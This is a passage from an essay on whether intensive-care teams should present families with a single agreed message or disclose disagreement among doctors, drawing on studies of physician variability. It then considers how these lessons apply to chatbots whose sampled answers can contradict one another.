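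Another argument for candor is fairness. Wilkinson and Truog (2013), in *The luck of the draw*, point out that decisions to provide or limit life support are associated with doctors' age, race, religion, personality and attitude to risk. Block and Nordenskjöld Syrous (2020), in *Physician-related variability in end-of-life decisions*, interviewed 19 intensive-care specialists in Sweden, who said that an outcome acceptable to one doctor could be unacceptable to another. A patient's treatment may therefore depend on who is on duty. *Conscientious Non-objection in Intensive Care* adds that families are often unaware of this. According to that paper, doctors who know their colleagues would offer a treatment should arguably offer it too, or at least tell the family that views differ.

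Supporters of a single message can reply that doctors should resolve these differences before involving the family. In *End of life care should not vary depending on provider*, Jennerich says variation is acceptable only when it comes from the patient, and that clinicians should work towards a common understanding beforehand. That would help when doctors differ over facts. For example, *Factors influencing withdrawal of life-sustaining treatments*, a review of research on severe brain injury, describes a survey in which doctors with enough experience of rehabilitation more often expected a good outcome and chose to continue treatment. Less experienced colleagues could learn from them.

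But doctors who agree about what makes life worth living may still disagree with the patient. Wilkinson, Truog and Savulescu (2015), in *In Favour of Medical Dissensus*, argue that hospitals should not require professional consensus before limiting treatment, because agreement is neither necessary nor sufficient for a decision to be right. *Current controversies and irresolvable disagreement* applies the idea to Vincent Lambert, a Frenchman with a severe brain injury whose relatives fought for years over whether doctors should keep him alive. It argues that the decision should follow Lambert's own values. Waiting until everybody agreed would itself have been a decision to continue treatment.

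This argument requires that the family know when another reasonable doctor would offer something different. A spokesperson can tell them that, so every clinician does not have to volunteer a personal opinion at the bedside.

### Uncertainty and uncoordinated disagreement

The two sides are therefore less opposed than they seem, because hospitals can be open about uncertainty without leaving families to discover disagreements by chance. Suppose the doctors treating the daughter's father meet before they speak to her. The lung specialist is hopeful because the father's oxygen levels have improved, and the kidney specialist is worried because the father's kidneys are failing. Together, they might tell her that he has perhaps a one-in-three chance of leaving the hospital alive, that they differ somewhat about the odds, and that his kidney tests over the next two days should make the outlook clearer.

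She now knows how uncertain the doctors are, why they differ and what to watch for. If she had heard the same two opinions in separate conversations, she might have concluded that one doctor was incompetent or was hiding something.

The meeting also helps the doctors work out which disagreements she needs to hear about. If the lung specialist disagreed only because he hadn't seen the latest kidney results, the disagreement ends once he reads them, and reporting it would only confuse her. If they disagree about whether survival with severe disability would be worth the treatment, no test will settle it, so they should tell her that doctors differ on this and ask what her father would have wanted. A nurse with a well-founded doubt may keep quiet in front of senior doctors, so the team has to ask for dissent before it writes its message.

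This approach is plausible but untested, since none of the five trials compared a joint account of a disagreement with a message that left the disagreement out. The closest support comes from the experiments in which people preferred sources that gave the same vague estimate.

### What differs when the adviser is an AI system

Clinicians often disagree because they know different things. A nurse may have watched a patient through a bad night, while the lung specialist saw his scan and the kidney specialist saw his blood tests. When they meet, they can learn from each other. Answers sampled from one model with the same context are all based on the same information, so comparing them doesn't bring together separate facts in this way.

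The advice to confer first therefore applies better to instances with different contexts. If one has the user's medical history and another has this morning's test results, they resemble the nurse and the specialists, so the system should combine this information before it answers.

Unanimous agreement in a clinical team is also probably stronger evidence than unanimous agreement among samples from one model. A nurse and two doctors who examine a patient separately bring different training and observations, which three samples from one model do not.

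The luck-of-the-draw objection applies almost literally to chatbots. A doctor's values may be arbitrary from the patient's point of view, but they are fairly stable, and the family can ask about them. When a chatbot samples a single answer, a pseudo-random number may determine whether the person with the pain is told to wait or to go, and no difference in experience or values explains the result.

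Coordinating answers takes much less money and staff time for a chatbot than for an intensive care team. PARTNER cost about $170 per patient, and in the Swiss trial, family nurses spent a median of more than four hours with each family. A chatbot can generate ten answers to an ordinary question without any staff. Developers therefore have less excuse for a system that never checks whether its answers agree, at least on questions with serious consequences.

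If a patient's daughter asks a kidney specialist the same question twice, an hour apart, he remembers his first answer and has reason to stand by it. A chatbot user can open a new conversation and get a fresh answer as many times as they like. This helps someone who wants to test an answer, but it also lets someone who hopes to stay at home keep asking until the chatbot tells them to wait.

Resolving disagreements out of sight also works less well when users ask the same question repeatedly. Suppose a chatbot would answer "wait" in 64 of 100 samples. If it gives one sample per conversation, two conversations will contradict each other 46% of the time. If it takes a vote of 15 samples before each reply, it will answer "wait" about 87% of the time, and two conversations will still conflict about 23% of the time. A hospital team can write down its agreed message and keep to it, while a chatbot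 with no memory of the earlier conversation has to vote again. But almost every vote would be split, so the chatbot could mention the split each time, giving users some warning that they might later receive the opposite recommendation.

One argument for a single message is weaker for chatbots than for clinicians. The daughter depends on the same clinicians for her father's care tomorrow, and she can't easily replace them if she stops trusting them. A chatbot user can consult another source without offending anyone or disrupting treatment. The trials also give no reason to expect consistent chatbot answers to reduce distress, because the best result came with a format that gave relatives more time to talk.

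The stakes are higher in intensive care in some ways and lower in others. Families there face graver decisions than most chatbot users, and they decide on behalf of someone else, which can leave them with lasting guilt. Many questions to a chatbot are trivial enough that an unexplained contradiction does no harm. But indecision is more dangerous for the person with a pain in their side than it is in the hospital, because that person is at home and may have nobody watching them. In the hospital, nurses and equipment monitor the father while his daughter tries to make sense of what the doctors have told her.
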